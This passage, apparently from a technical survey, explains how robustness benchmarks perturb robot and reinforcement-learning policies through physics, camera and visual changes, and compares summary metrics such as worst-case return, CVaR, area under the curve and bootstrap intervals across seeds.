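Many ranges extend by round numbers above and below the nominal value, such as 0.6 to 1.4 times normal gravity. Gravity on the Earth's surface varies by only about half a percent, but the test makes sense as a rough substitute for other errors, such as a robot that is heavier than its model assumes. It is an imperfect substitute because a heavier robot is also harder to accelerate sideways, and stronger gravity does not reproduce that.

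The range chosen for each change can determine which one looks most dangerous. Gu and colleagues raise gravity by up to 100%, Chen and colleagues change it by up to 40%, and Xu and colleagues use nominal changes of at most about 15%. Saying that policies tolerate gravity changes better than sensor noise is therefore meaningful only for specific amounts of each.

Some of the ranges in RobustRLlib come from earlier work on real robots. The humanoid's settings follow those used to train a physical humanoid for remote operation. For one combined test on Hopper, Chen and colleagues use ranges from the same project: link masses of 0.81 to 1.17 times normal, motor strength of 0.84 to 1.14 times normal, and an action delay of one or two steps. These ranges are better evidence than round numbers, but the original engineers chose them for training, where a generous margin is useful, and did not offer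 them as estimates of how often each value occurs. They also chose them for a humanoid, which has little in common with the one-legged Hopper.

Measurements from real hardware give the strongest basis for choosing the size of a perturbation. Chen and colleagues found from hardware logs that a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse carried out commands 83 milliseconds late, with errors of about 0.020 radians (just over one degree). They set both values as severity level Q2, so Q1 is milder than reality and Q3 and Q4 are harsher. A reader can then see how a policy performs at the measured values and how much margin it has. Logs from several robots over several months would be better, because they would show how much the delay varies and how often it reaches Q3.

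### One change at a time, or several?

Changing one factor at a time shows which factor caused a failure and requires fewer tests than combining changes. Hopper has eight altered values each for gravity, body and motor strength, which makes 24 single changes. Testing every combination of the three, with the normal values included, would take $9^3 = 729$ settings.

Tests that change one property at a time can miss failures that arise when changes reinforce each other. If a robot's motors have 80% of their normal strength, its strength-to-weight ratio is 0.80 times normal. If the motors are normal but the robot is 30% heavier, the ratio is 0.77 times normal. With both changes, it falls to 0.62, and a robot that could stand up in each separate test might be unable to. Changes can also offset each other, as when weak motors are combined with weak gravity, so a combined test is not always harder.

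In the combined Hopper test, Chen and colleagues vary friction, mass and motor strength together, occasionally push the robot's torso, add noise to its motors and delay its actions. They also test the components separately and find that the combination does more harm than any single one. Using both kinds of test is more informative than using the combined test alone, because it shows the total damage and the likely main cause.

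Xu and colleagues instead added disturbances one after another, in a three-hand version of *Für Elise*. They began with noisy observations, then also disturbed the rewards, the actions, gravity and finally the starting positions of the hands. Performance declined as they added more disturbances. Because the order was fixed, the results do not show how much each disturbance would reduce performance alone. Changing the starting positions, for example, might seem to have little effect only because the playing was already poor.

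Heat can weaken a motor and increase its friction at the same time, and a low battery can slow several joints at once. A benchmark that draws each factor independently at random will produce these combinations too rarely, and will produce others that no real fault would cause. None of the combined tests described here is based on evidence about which changes tend to occur together.

### Can any policy succeed?

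A low score under altered physics may mean either that the policy failed to adapt or that the task became impossible. For example, if friction in a maze exceeds the motors' maximum force, the robot cannot move under any policy.

Several conditions are extreme enough to raise this doubt. In one maze, Chen and colleagues reduce motor strength to 5% of normal. In a combined test based on an earlier robot-arm project, the mass of the arm's links ranges from 0.03 to 32 times normal, and motor strength from 0.18 to 5.7 times normal. A single draw could give the arm 20 times its usual mass and motors a fifth of their usual strength. Each task has the same reference scores in every condition, so a drop in score could have either explanation.

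A tester can check whether a drop in score comes from the policy or from a harder task by training a specialist policy for each condition. Suppose a policy scores 90 under nominal conditions and 40 with weak motors. If a specialist trained with weak motors scores 88, the task is still feasible and the original policy failed to adapt. If the specialist reaches only 45, most of the loss probably comes from the motors. The second conclusion is less certain, because the specialist may have trained badly. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a grid of 220 conditions would need at least 220 more training runs, but a benchmark's organisers would have to do this only once.

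An agent may also break a safety limit before any disturbance is added. Xu and colleagues trained two safety-constrained algorithms to play a piece with four hands while limiting the hands' power use. Under the strictest limit, a cost of 4.32 per episode, both algorithms still exceeded the limit on average after five million training steps. It may be impossible to play the piece within that limit, or the algorithms may have needed more training. Before attributing violations to weakened motors or delayed commands, a tester would need to find a policy that meets the limit without those disturbances.

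## How do benchmarks vary what the agent sees?

When a policy scores badly under altered physics, the task may have become impossible. Changes in appearance are often easier to interpret, because new wallpaper or evening light leaves the robot, the objects and the reward as they were. Let $s$ be the physical state and $z$ everything about the scene's appearance that is irrelevant to the task. The camera image is then

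$$o = h(s, z),$$

and a visual test changes only $z$. If the new image still shows everything the task requires, a drop in score means that the policy was relying on $z$. Blur, fog and blocked views are more ambiguous, since they can also hide part of $s$.

Most physics tests cannot reveal this kind of reliance, because their policies read joint angles and speeds directly and have no camera.

### Right for the wrong reason

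A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the right action that holds in the training data but does not explain why the action is right. Suppose a robot learns to fetch a cup in a kitchen where the cup always stands to the left of a blue kettle. "Reach for the cup" and "reach to the left of the kettle" produce the same movement and earn the same reward in every episode, so training does not favor the first rule. If somebody then moves the kettle, a robot following the second rule will reach for an empty spot, and more training with the original arrangement would not fix this.

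*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) points out that a popular set of simulated control tasks could not show whether irrelevant visual changes mislead an agent. The camera, lighting and background never changed, so every difference between two images was relevant to the task.

### Driving videos behind a game

Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the black background of Atari games with videos of driving cars. They played consecutive frames, so the background moved as it would in real life. Unlike random pixel noise, a video contains edges and moving objects that a network could mistake for part of the game.

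Training and testing used the same 840 videos, so a good score shows that an agent can learn despite a busy background, but not that it can cope with backgrounds it hasn't seen.

The researchers also replaced the floor beneath four simulated robots with videos. They found that the robots' policies ignored the image completely, so they left these tasks out of their proposed benchmark.

Stone and colleagues varied three aspects of six control tasks, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They first trained agents without any distractions, then measured how much change the best methods could tolerate:

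| What changes | Setting at which the best methods lost half their score | What that setting means |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.2 | Angles up to 18 degrees from normal, distance 0.9 to 1.3 times normal |
| Object colours | 0.6 | Each colour channel moves by up to 60% of its range |
| Background | Below 0.1 | A video blended in at less than 10% strength |

The agents performed fairly well under strong colour changes but failed when a faint video appeared behind the robot. They were trained with random cropping, which shows the network slightly different portions of each frame. Cropping was essential for learning the undisturbed tasks and raised one algorithm's average score on them from 265 to 836, but it gave little protection against new backgrounds.

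Training with distractions helped most with backgrounds and hardly at all with colours. As Stone and colleagues added more training videos, scores on 30 unseen videos rose, then levelled off. Moving backgrounds worked better in training than still ones, perhaps because they show the agent more variety in each episode.

Combining the three distractions reduced scores by more than their separate effects would predict. For example, if each distraction alone left 80% of the score, independent effects would leave $0.8^3$, or 51%, and the combined result would be lower than that. Two families of algorithms performed about equally well on the undisturbed tasks, but one was clearly better under the combined distractions, so a developer could not have chosen between them from the standard benchmark.

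### Robot arms and learning by imitation

Later benchmarks used robot arms that handle objects. In *THE COLOSSEUM* (2024), Pumacay, Singh and colleagues varied the lighting, background, tabletop and camera position, as well as the colour, size and physical properties of objects. They tested these changes in simulation and on a physical robot, and identified which reduced success most.

The models in that benchmark learned by *behaviour cloning*, a form of imitation in which a network copies the actions in recorded demonstrations and receives no reward. Most vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands, also learn by imitation. Spurious correlations can arise under both imitation and reinforcement learning, but a weakness in an imitation-trained model is not evidence about reinforcement learning. Getting that evidence requires comparing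 an imitation-trained model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes one such comparison, testing ten models on 40 tabletop tasks from an earlier benchmark, LIBERO. Nine had been trained only on recorded data. The tenth, RIPT-VLA, started as the imitation-trained OpenVLA-OFT and was then trained in a simulator, with a reward only for completing the task.

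The researchers made seven kinds of change. Five alter the scene or its image: the main camera's viewpoint, the lighting, the background textures, image noise (including blur and fog), and the layout of objects. The other two alter the arm's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. These are the success rates, in per cent, for five of the models:

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | pi-0 | UniVLA | RIPT-VLA |
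|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 4.3 | 58.3 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 | 87.9 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 90.4 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 25.3 | 73.8 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 34.3 | 76.5 |
| Starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 50.3 | 36.7 |
| Instruction wording | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 | 80.1 |

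All five models perform about equally well on the original tasks, but under a new viewpoint their success rates range from 4% to 60%. Reinforcement learning made little difference. RIPT-VLA scored within three points of OpenVLA-OFT under all seven kinds of change, and slightly lower under six of them.

Changing the background harmed OpenVLA-OFT less than any other visual change, although it had harmed Stone and colleagues' agents the most. The OpenVLA-OFT test changed the texture of walls and tables, whereas Stone and colleagues played videos behind the robot. They also trained small networks on a single unchanging scene, while OpenVLA-OFT builds on a model that had already learned from large collections of images and over 970,000 robot recordings.

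Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest, but the camera changes are hard to call modest. Some tests move the camera 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, and others move it back to as much as twice its normal distance. A person could still do the task from these positions, so the tests are fair, but the low scores do not measure the effect of knocking a camera a few degrees out of line.

The test also moves only the main camera. A model that uses a second camera on the robot's wrist keeps one familiar view, which probably explains much of the gap between the first two columns. In a separate check with the main camera blacked out and the wrist camera still working, three models succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

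### Difficulty defined by failure

Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 altered tasks and removed those that all or most of their baseline models could solve, leaving 10,030 in the final benchmark. They sorted these into five levels by how many of four chosen models succeeded. Level 5 contains the tasks that none of the four solved.

These levels reflect how many of the four models fail, not how far a change is from nominal conditions. A small change that makes all four fail is at level 5, and a drastic one that they all handle is at level 1. The definition therefore guarantees that performance falls from level 1 to level 5 for those four models. Removing easy tasks also selects for failure, which makes the benchmark slightly adversarial even though each change is ordinary.

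The removal had a small effect. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate after a change of starting pose fell from 37.2% on the wider set to 31.9% on the final set, while its other rates changed by less than four points, and some rose.

### Stable scores from ignored inputs

A model can also be insensitive to a change because it ignores the input that changed. OpenVLA-OFT coped well with reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues tested it with no instruction. Its success rate barely changed on the tasks about picking out different objects. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robot still fetched the original object in most of the recordings they examined.

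In training, the arrangement of the scene had always revealed the target, so the model did not need the instructions to find it. Tests with reworded instructions would never expose this spurious correlation, because the correct action stays the same. A benchmark also needs changes that *should* alter the policy's behaviour.

Several models did much worse when the target object was moved, but extra objects on the table barely affected them. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised positions. The results fit that explanation, although a new position can also require a harder reach.

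They also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, running each pair 2,000 times. Let $q_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $q_{10}$ and $q_{01}$ the rates with one, and $q_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{q_{11}\,q_{00} - q_{10}\,q_{01}}{(q_{00}+q_{10}+q_{01}+q_{11})^2}.$$

$\Delta$ is zero when each perturbation cuts the success rate by the same proportion whether or not the other is present. With the rates in the table, a new viewpoint and image noise together would then give a success rate of $59.7 \times 76.7 / 97.1$, or about 47%. A negative $\Delta$ means that the actual rate is lower. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative values, in line with the 2021 result for combined distractions.

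### Training on the changes

Fei and colleagues next trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful recordings from altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 67.9% to 79.5% on the benchmark overall and from 55.6% to 92.8% under new viewpoints.

The training viewpoints differed from the test viewpoints by only 5 degrees, so the viewpoint test mostly measures interpolation. The recordings did not vary the arm's starting pose, and the rate on tests that did vary it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, so training on one kind of change evidently gave limited help with another.

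Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, instead changed the reinforcement learning that follows imitation. They add two penalties to the loss of the standard algorithm PPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\lVert \nabla_s \log \pi(a \mid s)\rVert^2,\, G)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \mu(s) - \mu_{\text{old}}(s)\rVert^2\big].$$

Here $s$ is the model's input. The first penalty discourages large changes in the action probabilities when the input changes slightly, with $G$ as an upper limit. The second keeps the average action $\mu$ close to its value before the latest update. Training also adds noise to observations and actions, and in one version the noise grows as the model succeeds more often.

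The researchers tested the models on LIBERO with five image changes (shifts, rotations, colour changes, blocked areas and erased areas), applied to both cameras. They also combined a rotated image with noisy motor commands. These are success rates in per cent:

| Model | Shifted image | Rotated image | Altered colours | Average of all five | Rotation and motor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT (imitation) | 40.2 | 75.1 | 95.9 | 80.6 | 69.5 |
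| RIPT-VLA (added reinforcement learning) | 39.5 | 79.0 | 95.1 | 80.8 | 78.2 |
| RobustVLA | 42.1 | 82.6 | 95.6 | 82.5 | 78.7 |
| RobustVLA with adjusted noise | 41.1 | 82.8 | 92.3 | 82.2 | 82.1 |

For image changes alone, ordinary reinforcement learning added almost nothing, and the penalties added less than two points. In the combined test, the gain from imitation to RIPT-VLA was larger, at nearly nine points, but about nine-tenths of it came from one group of long tasks, in which success rose from 40.8% to 72.2%. Reinforcement learning may help a robot recover from small errors that build up over many steps, which would matter less in short tasks.

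Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also tested three models trained by reinforcement learning on fixed recordings, without further practice. These averaged 60% to 61% under the image changes, while pi-0, which was trained by imitation, averaged 66.5%. We can therefore infer little about how well a model handles visual change from the fact that it was trained by reinforcement learning.

### Scores in 2026

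Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports that a model trained on the standard demonstrations scored 87.8% overall, 2.1 points above the imitation-trained pi-0.5. It succeeded in 96.2% of tasks with a new starting pose, whereas none of Fei and colleagues' ten models had reached 51%, so that weakness was clearly not inherent to this kind of model. The paper reports that large changes of viewpoint and layout remain a problem.

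Good results on the original tasks do not guarantee robustness. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested another model, ABot-M0, which had no extra training on altered scenes. ABot-M0 completed 96.75% of the original LIBERO tasks and 80.03% of the 10,030 altered ones. On the tasks about different objects, its success rate fell from 100% (500 out of 500) to 83.4%.

A newer benchmark, LIBERO-Gen, tests for both kinds of mistake that Fei and colleagues found. Its paper, *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, reports that high-scoring models fail after trivial changes to the scene, but keep behaving the same way when the meaning of the task changes.

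Systems that learn to predict the results of actions and plan with those predictions also have visual weaknesses. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tests such systems on pushing a T-shaped block into place. Changing the colour of the canvas behind the block cut the success rate of two systems from 50.8% to 6.0%. A third system, which used visual features learned from a large general image collection, fell from 20% to 10%. When the pusher's colour changed instead, the first two fell to 12% and 8%, while the third fell only to 18%. General visual training may reduce reliance on colour, but the third system succeeded too rarely on the undisturbed task to settle the question.

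### Why blur did more harm than brightness

All these benchmarks need a way to measure the size of a visual change. The obvious measure, how much the pixels change, can be misleading, as a test by Chen and colleagues shows. They trained pi-0.5 on demonstrations of the two-armed battery task mentioned earlier. The model received three camera images and 14 joint readings. They then varied eight factors, covering the images, the joint readings, the commands, their timing and the physics.

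The model kept 0.95 of its nominal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 0.33 under the strongest blur. By the benchmark's measure, that blur altered the images by 13%. The strongest brightness change altered them about seven times as much but reduced performance very little.

A row of seven pixels with a thin bright line, such as the edge of a battery, shows how this can happen:

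| Version | Pixel values | Average change | Contrast between line and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 100, 100, 200, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Brighter | 150, 150, 150, 250, 150, 150, 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Blurred | 100, 100, 133, 133, 133, 100, 100 | 19 | 33 |

Brightening changes every pixel but keeps the line sharp and in the same place. Blurring changes the pixels less than half as much on average, but it removes two-thirds of the contrast and spreads the line over three pixels. A robot fitting a battery into a slot needs the position of the line far more than the right overall brightness. Brightness could matter more in another task, such as telling whether a warning lamp is lit.

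Pixel distance therefore cannot be used to compare the severity of different kinds of visual change. Perceptual measures do not fully solve this problem either, as the blurred Pong images showed. As with motor delays, it is more informative to describe each change by its cause, such as degrees of camera movement or millimetres of focus error, and to compare it with measurements from working robots.

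Chen and colleagues' figures of 0.95 and 0.33 measure how closely the model's joints followed a recorded demonstration, not how often it succeeded. A robot could lose points for inserting the battery by a different route, or score well by following the recording closely but missing the slot by two millimetres. This could make gravity look more harmless than it is, because strong motors can keep the joints on course even if the battery slips from the gripper. The result under blur clearly shows that the model's behaviour changed, but finding out how often it failed would require counting inserted batteries.

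## Which numbers summarise robustness?

Chen and colleagues' main grid has 110 altered conditions for online methods. With five trained policies per method and 20 episodes per condition, each method produces 11,000 returns. Papers reduce so many returns to one or two numbers, and the choice of number can determine which policy looks more robust.

### Two policies and five gravity settings

Here is an invented example. Two policies control Hopper, the one-legged robot, for 20 episodes at each of five gravity settings:

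| Gravity, times normal | Fast policy: average return | Fast policy: falls | Slow policy: average return | Slow policy: falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1,200 | 12 | 2,000 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2,900 | 1 | 2,300 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 3,300 | 0 | 2,500 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 3,000 | 1 | 2,300 | 3 |
| 1.4 | 1,600 | 11 | 1,900 | 4 |

The fast policy is steady near normal gravity but usually falls at the extremes, while the slow policy stumbles occasionally at every gravity setting. The fast policy has a higher average return (2,400 against 2,200), but the slow policy has a higher minimum return (1,900 against 1,200) and falls in fewer episodes (16% against 25%).

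Real policies disagree in the same way. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, varied three physical properties, such as friction and body mass, for each of five simulated robots. They scored each training method by its worst setting and by its average over all settings. On their scale, standard training scores 0 and M2TD3, which trains against the most harmful physics it can find, scores 1:

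| Training method | Worst setting | Average setting |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (TD3) | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL (an adversary pushes the robot) | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP (an adversary alters the actions) | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 performs best in the worst setting, while domain randomisation performs best on average. RARL does better than standard training on one of these measures and worse on the other. Results varied widely between training runs, though, and Zouitine and colleagues warn that this variation rules out firm conclusions in many of the tasks.

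### Putting tasks on one scale

Returns in different tasks have different units, so a benchmark has to rescale them before averaging across tasks. Chen and colleagues use a *normalised score* with two fixed anchors per task:

$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $\bar R$ is the policy's average return. Hopper's anchors are −20.27, from a random policy, and 3,234.3, from an expert one. The fast policy's average of 2,400 becomes 74, and the slow policy's 2,200 becomes 68.

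Fixed anchors can change a ranking across tasks but not within one task, where the same linear formula converts every return to a score. The upper anchor is an expert's return in Hopper, a standard algorithm's return in the moon-landing game, and a physical ceiling of 5.5 goals per episode in one of the mazes, so a score of 80 means something different in each.

Suppose method X earns 2,500 in Hopper and reaches 2.0 goals per episode in a second maze, while method Y earns 1,900 and reaches 2.7 goals. The benchmark's upper anchor for that maze is 3.28 goals, the result of a standard algorithm. With this anchor, Y leads by 70.7 to 69.2. If the anchor were 5.5, the other maze's ceiling, X would lead by 56.9 to 54.0.

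Normalising scores with anchors taken from other methods' results also brings in those methods' noise. Zouitine and colleagues divide by the gap between the scores of M2TD3 and standard training, so a small gap magnifies every difference. In the humanoid stand-up task, M2TD3 scores 1 by definition, but the reported spread across its runs is ±3.32. NR-MDP's average worst-setting score of −0.58 comes mostly from its −2.22 on this task, and its average over the other four robots is −0.18.

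A second way to rescale is to divide each policy's return by its own nominal return:

$$K(\pi, \phi) = \frac{J(\pi, \phi)}{J(\pi, \phi_0)},$$

where $\phi_0$ stands for nominal conditions. This *fraction of nominal performance retained* measures how sensitive a policy is, not how good it is. Under the four altered gravity settings, the fast policy averages 2,175 and the slow one 2,125, so the fast policy is slightly better even there. But it retains only 66% of its nominal return, and the slow policy retains 85%. A policy can raise this number simply by doing worse under nominal conditions.

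The fraction retained also depends on where the reward's zero lies. In a task that always lasts 1,000 steps, adding 1 to every reward raises the total by 1,000 but does not change which behaviour is best. A drop from 100 to 50, which retains 50%, becomes a drop from 1,100 to 1,050, which retains 95%. Subtracting a fixed minimum score first, as Korkmaz's normalised impact does, avoids this problem.

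### Averages and areas

An average over a grid of conditions has the general form

$$G(\pi) = \sum_{\phi} w_\phi\, J(\pi, \phi), \qquad \sum_\phi w_\phi = 1.$$

Most papers give every setting the same weight $w_\phi$. This is simple, but it is still a choice.

Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, complained that the field had no standard metric and proposed an *area under the curve*. They vary one physical quantity $v$, plot the return $r(v)$, and divide the area under the plot by its width:

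$$\text{Robust-AUC} = \frac{1}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}} \int_{v_{\min}}^{v_{\max}} r(v)\,dv.$$

This is the average return if every value in the range is equally likely. Joining the five gravity results with straight lines gives 2,650 for the fast policy and 2,263 for the slow one. The fast policy's lead almost doubles, from 200 to 387, using the same data. This happens because the two end settings, where the fast policy does badly, each border only one segment of the curve and so get half the weight of the others.

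*RORL* (2022) makes the choice of weights explicit. For returns $R_1, \dots, R_N$ at $N$ increasing attack strengths, it reports the plain mean and also a version in which stronger disturbances count for more:

$$\frac{2}{N(N+1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} i\, R_i.$$

In the gravity example, the two milder changes form the first level and the two extremes the second. The fast policy leads by 2,175 to 2,125 when the levels have equal weight, but the slow policy leads by 2,067 to 1,917 when the second level counts twice. The method proposed in *RORL* beat the two methods it was compared with under both weightings, so the weights did not change which method came first. Reporting both scores takes little extra work and shows whether the weights affect the result.

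Researchers still use areas of this kind. *ARB4WM* (2026) computes one over a range of attack strengths and normalises it by clean performance.

### The bad end of the results

The *minimum over the grid* is the lowest average return in any setting tried, $\min_{\phi} J(\pi,\phi)$. It can be too high, because a worse setting may lie between grid points. It can also be too low, because each average is measured with noise, and taking the minimum favours averages that the noise has lowered.

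The second error grows with the number of settings. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* varies two properties, such as mass and friction, on a square grid and reports the lowest average return at each distance $\rho$ from the centre. There are 8 settings one step out and 24 three steps out. If a policy were equally good in all of them and each measured average had a standard error of 100, the lowest of 8 would typically be about 140 too low and the lowest of 24 about 195 too low. The policy would wrongly seem to get worse with distance. Running the worst setting again with fresh episodes removes this bias.

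*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which comes from finance, is the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of results:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,X \mid X \le q_\alpha\,],$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the value below which a share $\alpha$ of the results fall. It depends less on a single outlier than the minimum does, but the choice of $\alpha$ matters. Take the earlier robot that meets dry floors 90% of the time, wet floors 9% and ice 1%, where policy A earns 100, 90 and 10 and policy B earns 80, 80 and 70. Over exactly the worst 5% of runs, A averages 74 and B 78. Over the worst 10%, A averages 82 and B 79. Small samples are another problem, because the worst 5% of 20 episodes is one episode.

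For safety limits, the *rate of budget violation* is the share of $n$ episodes whose cost $C_i$ exceeds the budget $d$:

$$V = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,C_i > d\,].$$

If the budget is 20, the share of episodes that exceed it counts an episode with a cost of 21 the same as one with a cost of 400. Average cost reflects the difference but can hide a rare episode with a very high cost, so both are worth reporting. Neither can be inferred from task performance. In Chen and colleagues' drawer task, agents trained with two different methods each opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes, but those trained with one method exceeded their joint-limit budget in every episode, while those trained with the other did so in 16%.

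A violation rate or fall rate estimates the *failure probability* only if the tester drew the test conditions from the distribution $D$ for which that probability is defined. The slow policy's 16% therefore estimates its failure probability only if its users meet the five gravity settings equally often.

The failure probability also depends on how long an episode lasts. If a robot falls in 10% of 20-second episodes and its risk of falling stays constant, it would fall in about 79% of five-minute episodes. Estimating very small failure probabilities requires far more episodes than these benchmarks run, or special sampling methods.

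### Reliability under unchanged conditions

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning had already made CVaR part of what a policy is trained to optimise. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used it to measure how much results vary when the task stays the same. They separated three sources of variation and measured the spread and the risk of each:

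| What varies | Spread | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Performance over time within one training run | Interquartile range of the changes, in a sliding window | CVaR of sudden drops, and of drops below the earlier peak |
| Separate training runs | Interquartile range | CVaR of final performance |
| Episodes of one finished policy | Interquartile range | CVaR |

The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so it does not reflect the lowest and highest quarters of the results. A policy that earns 3,000 in 80 episodes and 200 in the other 20 has an interquartile range of zero, even though it fails one time in five. The risk column is meant to reveal such failures. It also shows why "CVaR" alone is an incomplete label, because the term can refer to the worst 5% of training runs or the worst 5% of a finished policy's episodes.

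Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times each on simulated robot tasks, then ran every finished policy 30 times. The algorithms SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training, but their finished policies did relatively poorly on both spread and risk. To combine results across tasks, the researchers ranked the algorithms within each task and averaged the ranks. This avoids the problem of choosing anchors but ignores the size of the differences, so a one-point lead counts as much as a thousand-point lead.

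Their metrics are still used. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies them to agents that defend computer networks. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines them with measures specific to epidemic control, where average reward could not distinguish between the algorithms.

### Performance over time

Averages also discard the order of results. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with three imaginary agents that have the same average return of 10 under a worsening shift. One stays level, one declines slowly, and one starts highest and finishes lowest. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that Chan and colleagues' metrics, which compare repeated runs of a trained policy, are unlikely to capture performance after a significant change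 in the environment.

They propose two procedures. If the tester controls the shift, one copy of the agent meets it at episode $T$ while a second copy carries on undisturbed. With $X(t)$ for performance in episode $t$, the cumulative impact is

$$\sum_{t \ge T} \big[\,X_{\text{shifted}}(t) - X_{\text{undisturbed}}(t)\,\big].$$

This is a *difference-in-differences*, a method from economics that also subtracts any gap that existed between the two groups before the change. In a deterministic simulator with fixed random seeds, that gap is zero because the copies behave identically until $T$. The paper acknowledges that it does not account for environments with their own randomness, so its analysis does not cover real robots.

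If the tester does not control the shift, they recommend forecasting. From the latest level $\ell$ and trend $b$, the forecast $h$ episodes ahead is

$$\ell + b\,(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^h), \qquad 0 < \delta < 1,$$

with a 99% prediction interval around it. One agent counts as significantly better only if its forecast is higher and the intervals do not overlap. The damping factor $\delta$ builds in an optimistic assumption about decline. With $\delta = 0.9$, a policy that now earns 2,000 and loses 20 per episode levels off at about 1,820 in the forecast. A worn bearing would keep wearing.

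On Atari games, A2C and PPO ranked differently under the two procedures. A2C was generally more robust when every frame after the midpoint was attacked. When attacks came at random, PPO had the higher forecasts, though the intervals overlapped in most games. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that PPO recovers between attacks, so how often a disturbance occurs can matter as much as how strong it is.

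The other experiment replaced members of a five-agent team in a power-grid simulation. Replacing one agent with an untrained one did more damage than replacing three with trained agents from outside the team. Neither experiment involved gradual wear or changing weather, the conditions for which the approach seems best suited.

### Training seeds and episodes

All these numbers are estimates, and two kinds of chance affect them. One is luck within an episode, such as the starting position. The other is luck in training, because retraining with a new random seed can produce a much better or worse policy. If $\sigma_s$ is the spread between trained policies and $\sigma_e$ the spread between episodes of one policy, the average over $S$ seeds with $E$ episodes each has variance

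$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{S E}.$$

More episodes shrink only the second term.

Suppose five seeds give average returns of 2,900, 3,000, 3,000, 3,100 and 1,000, each over 20 episodes with similar returns. The overall average is 2,600. Treating the 100 episodes as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 2,440 to 2,760, which is far too narrow because the 20 low returns all come from one unlucky seed. Resampling the seeds gives an interval of about 1,800 to 3,040.

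The purpose of the test determines which source of randomness matters. Comparing training methods requires training each one with many seeds. For an engineer about to install one particular policy, the seed is already fixed, so the test needs many episodes of that policy.

Chen and colleagues compute their intervals with a *stratified bootstrap*:

1. They average each seed's 20 episodes in each condition, which leaves five numbers per condition.
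2. For each method and task, they draw five seeds at random with replacement, so some seeds appear more than once and others drop out.
3. They use the same draw for every condition in that task and recompute the result.
4. They repeat this 10,000 times to get a 95% interval.

"Stratified" means drawing seeds separately within each method and task. The third step matters because a seed that performs badly under weak gravity may also perform badly under strong gravity. Drawing new seeds for each condition would let good and bad results cancel out, which would usually make the interval too narrow.

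Resampling five seeds with replacement gives only 126 distinct combinations, so ten thousand bootstrap repetitions do not make up for having so few seeds. The bootstrap standard error of a mean is also smaller than the usual estimate, by about 11% for five values and 18% for three. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that bootstrap confidence intervals from three runs were too narrow.

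Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small sets of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Median scores varied so much that reliable comparisons needed 50 to 100 runs. They recommend the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of all runs, as a steadier summary. It suits comparisons of learning algorithms but is a poor choice for safety, because it leaves out the lowest quarter of the results.

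Readers also need to know what is being compared to interpret an interval. Chen and colleagues report that a family of methods that train on futures generated by a learned model scored 9.8 points above the average standard method (interval 7.9 to 11.7). The gain over the algorithm these methods build on was 2.5 points (interval −0.3 to 4.9), so most of the lead came from the underlying algorithm. Neither interval includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks and conditions, because the bootstrap resamples only seeds.

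### Whose frequencies?

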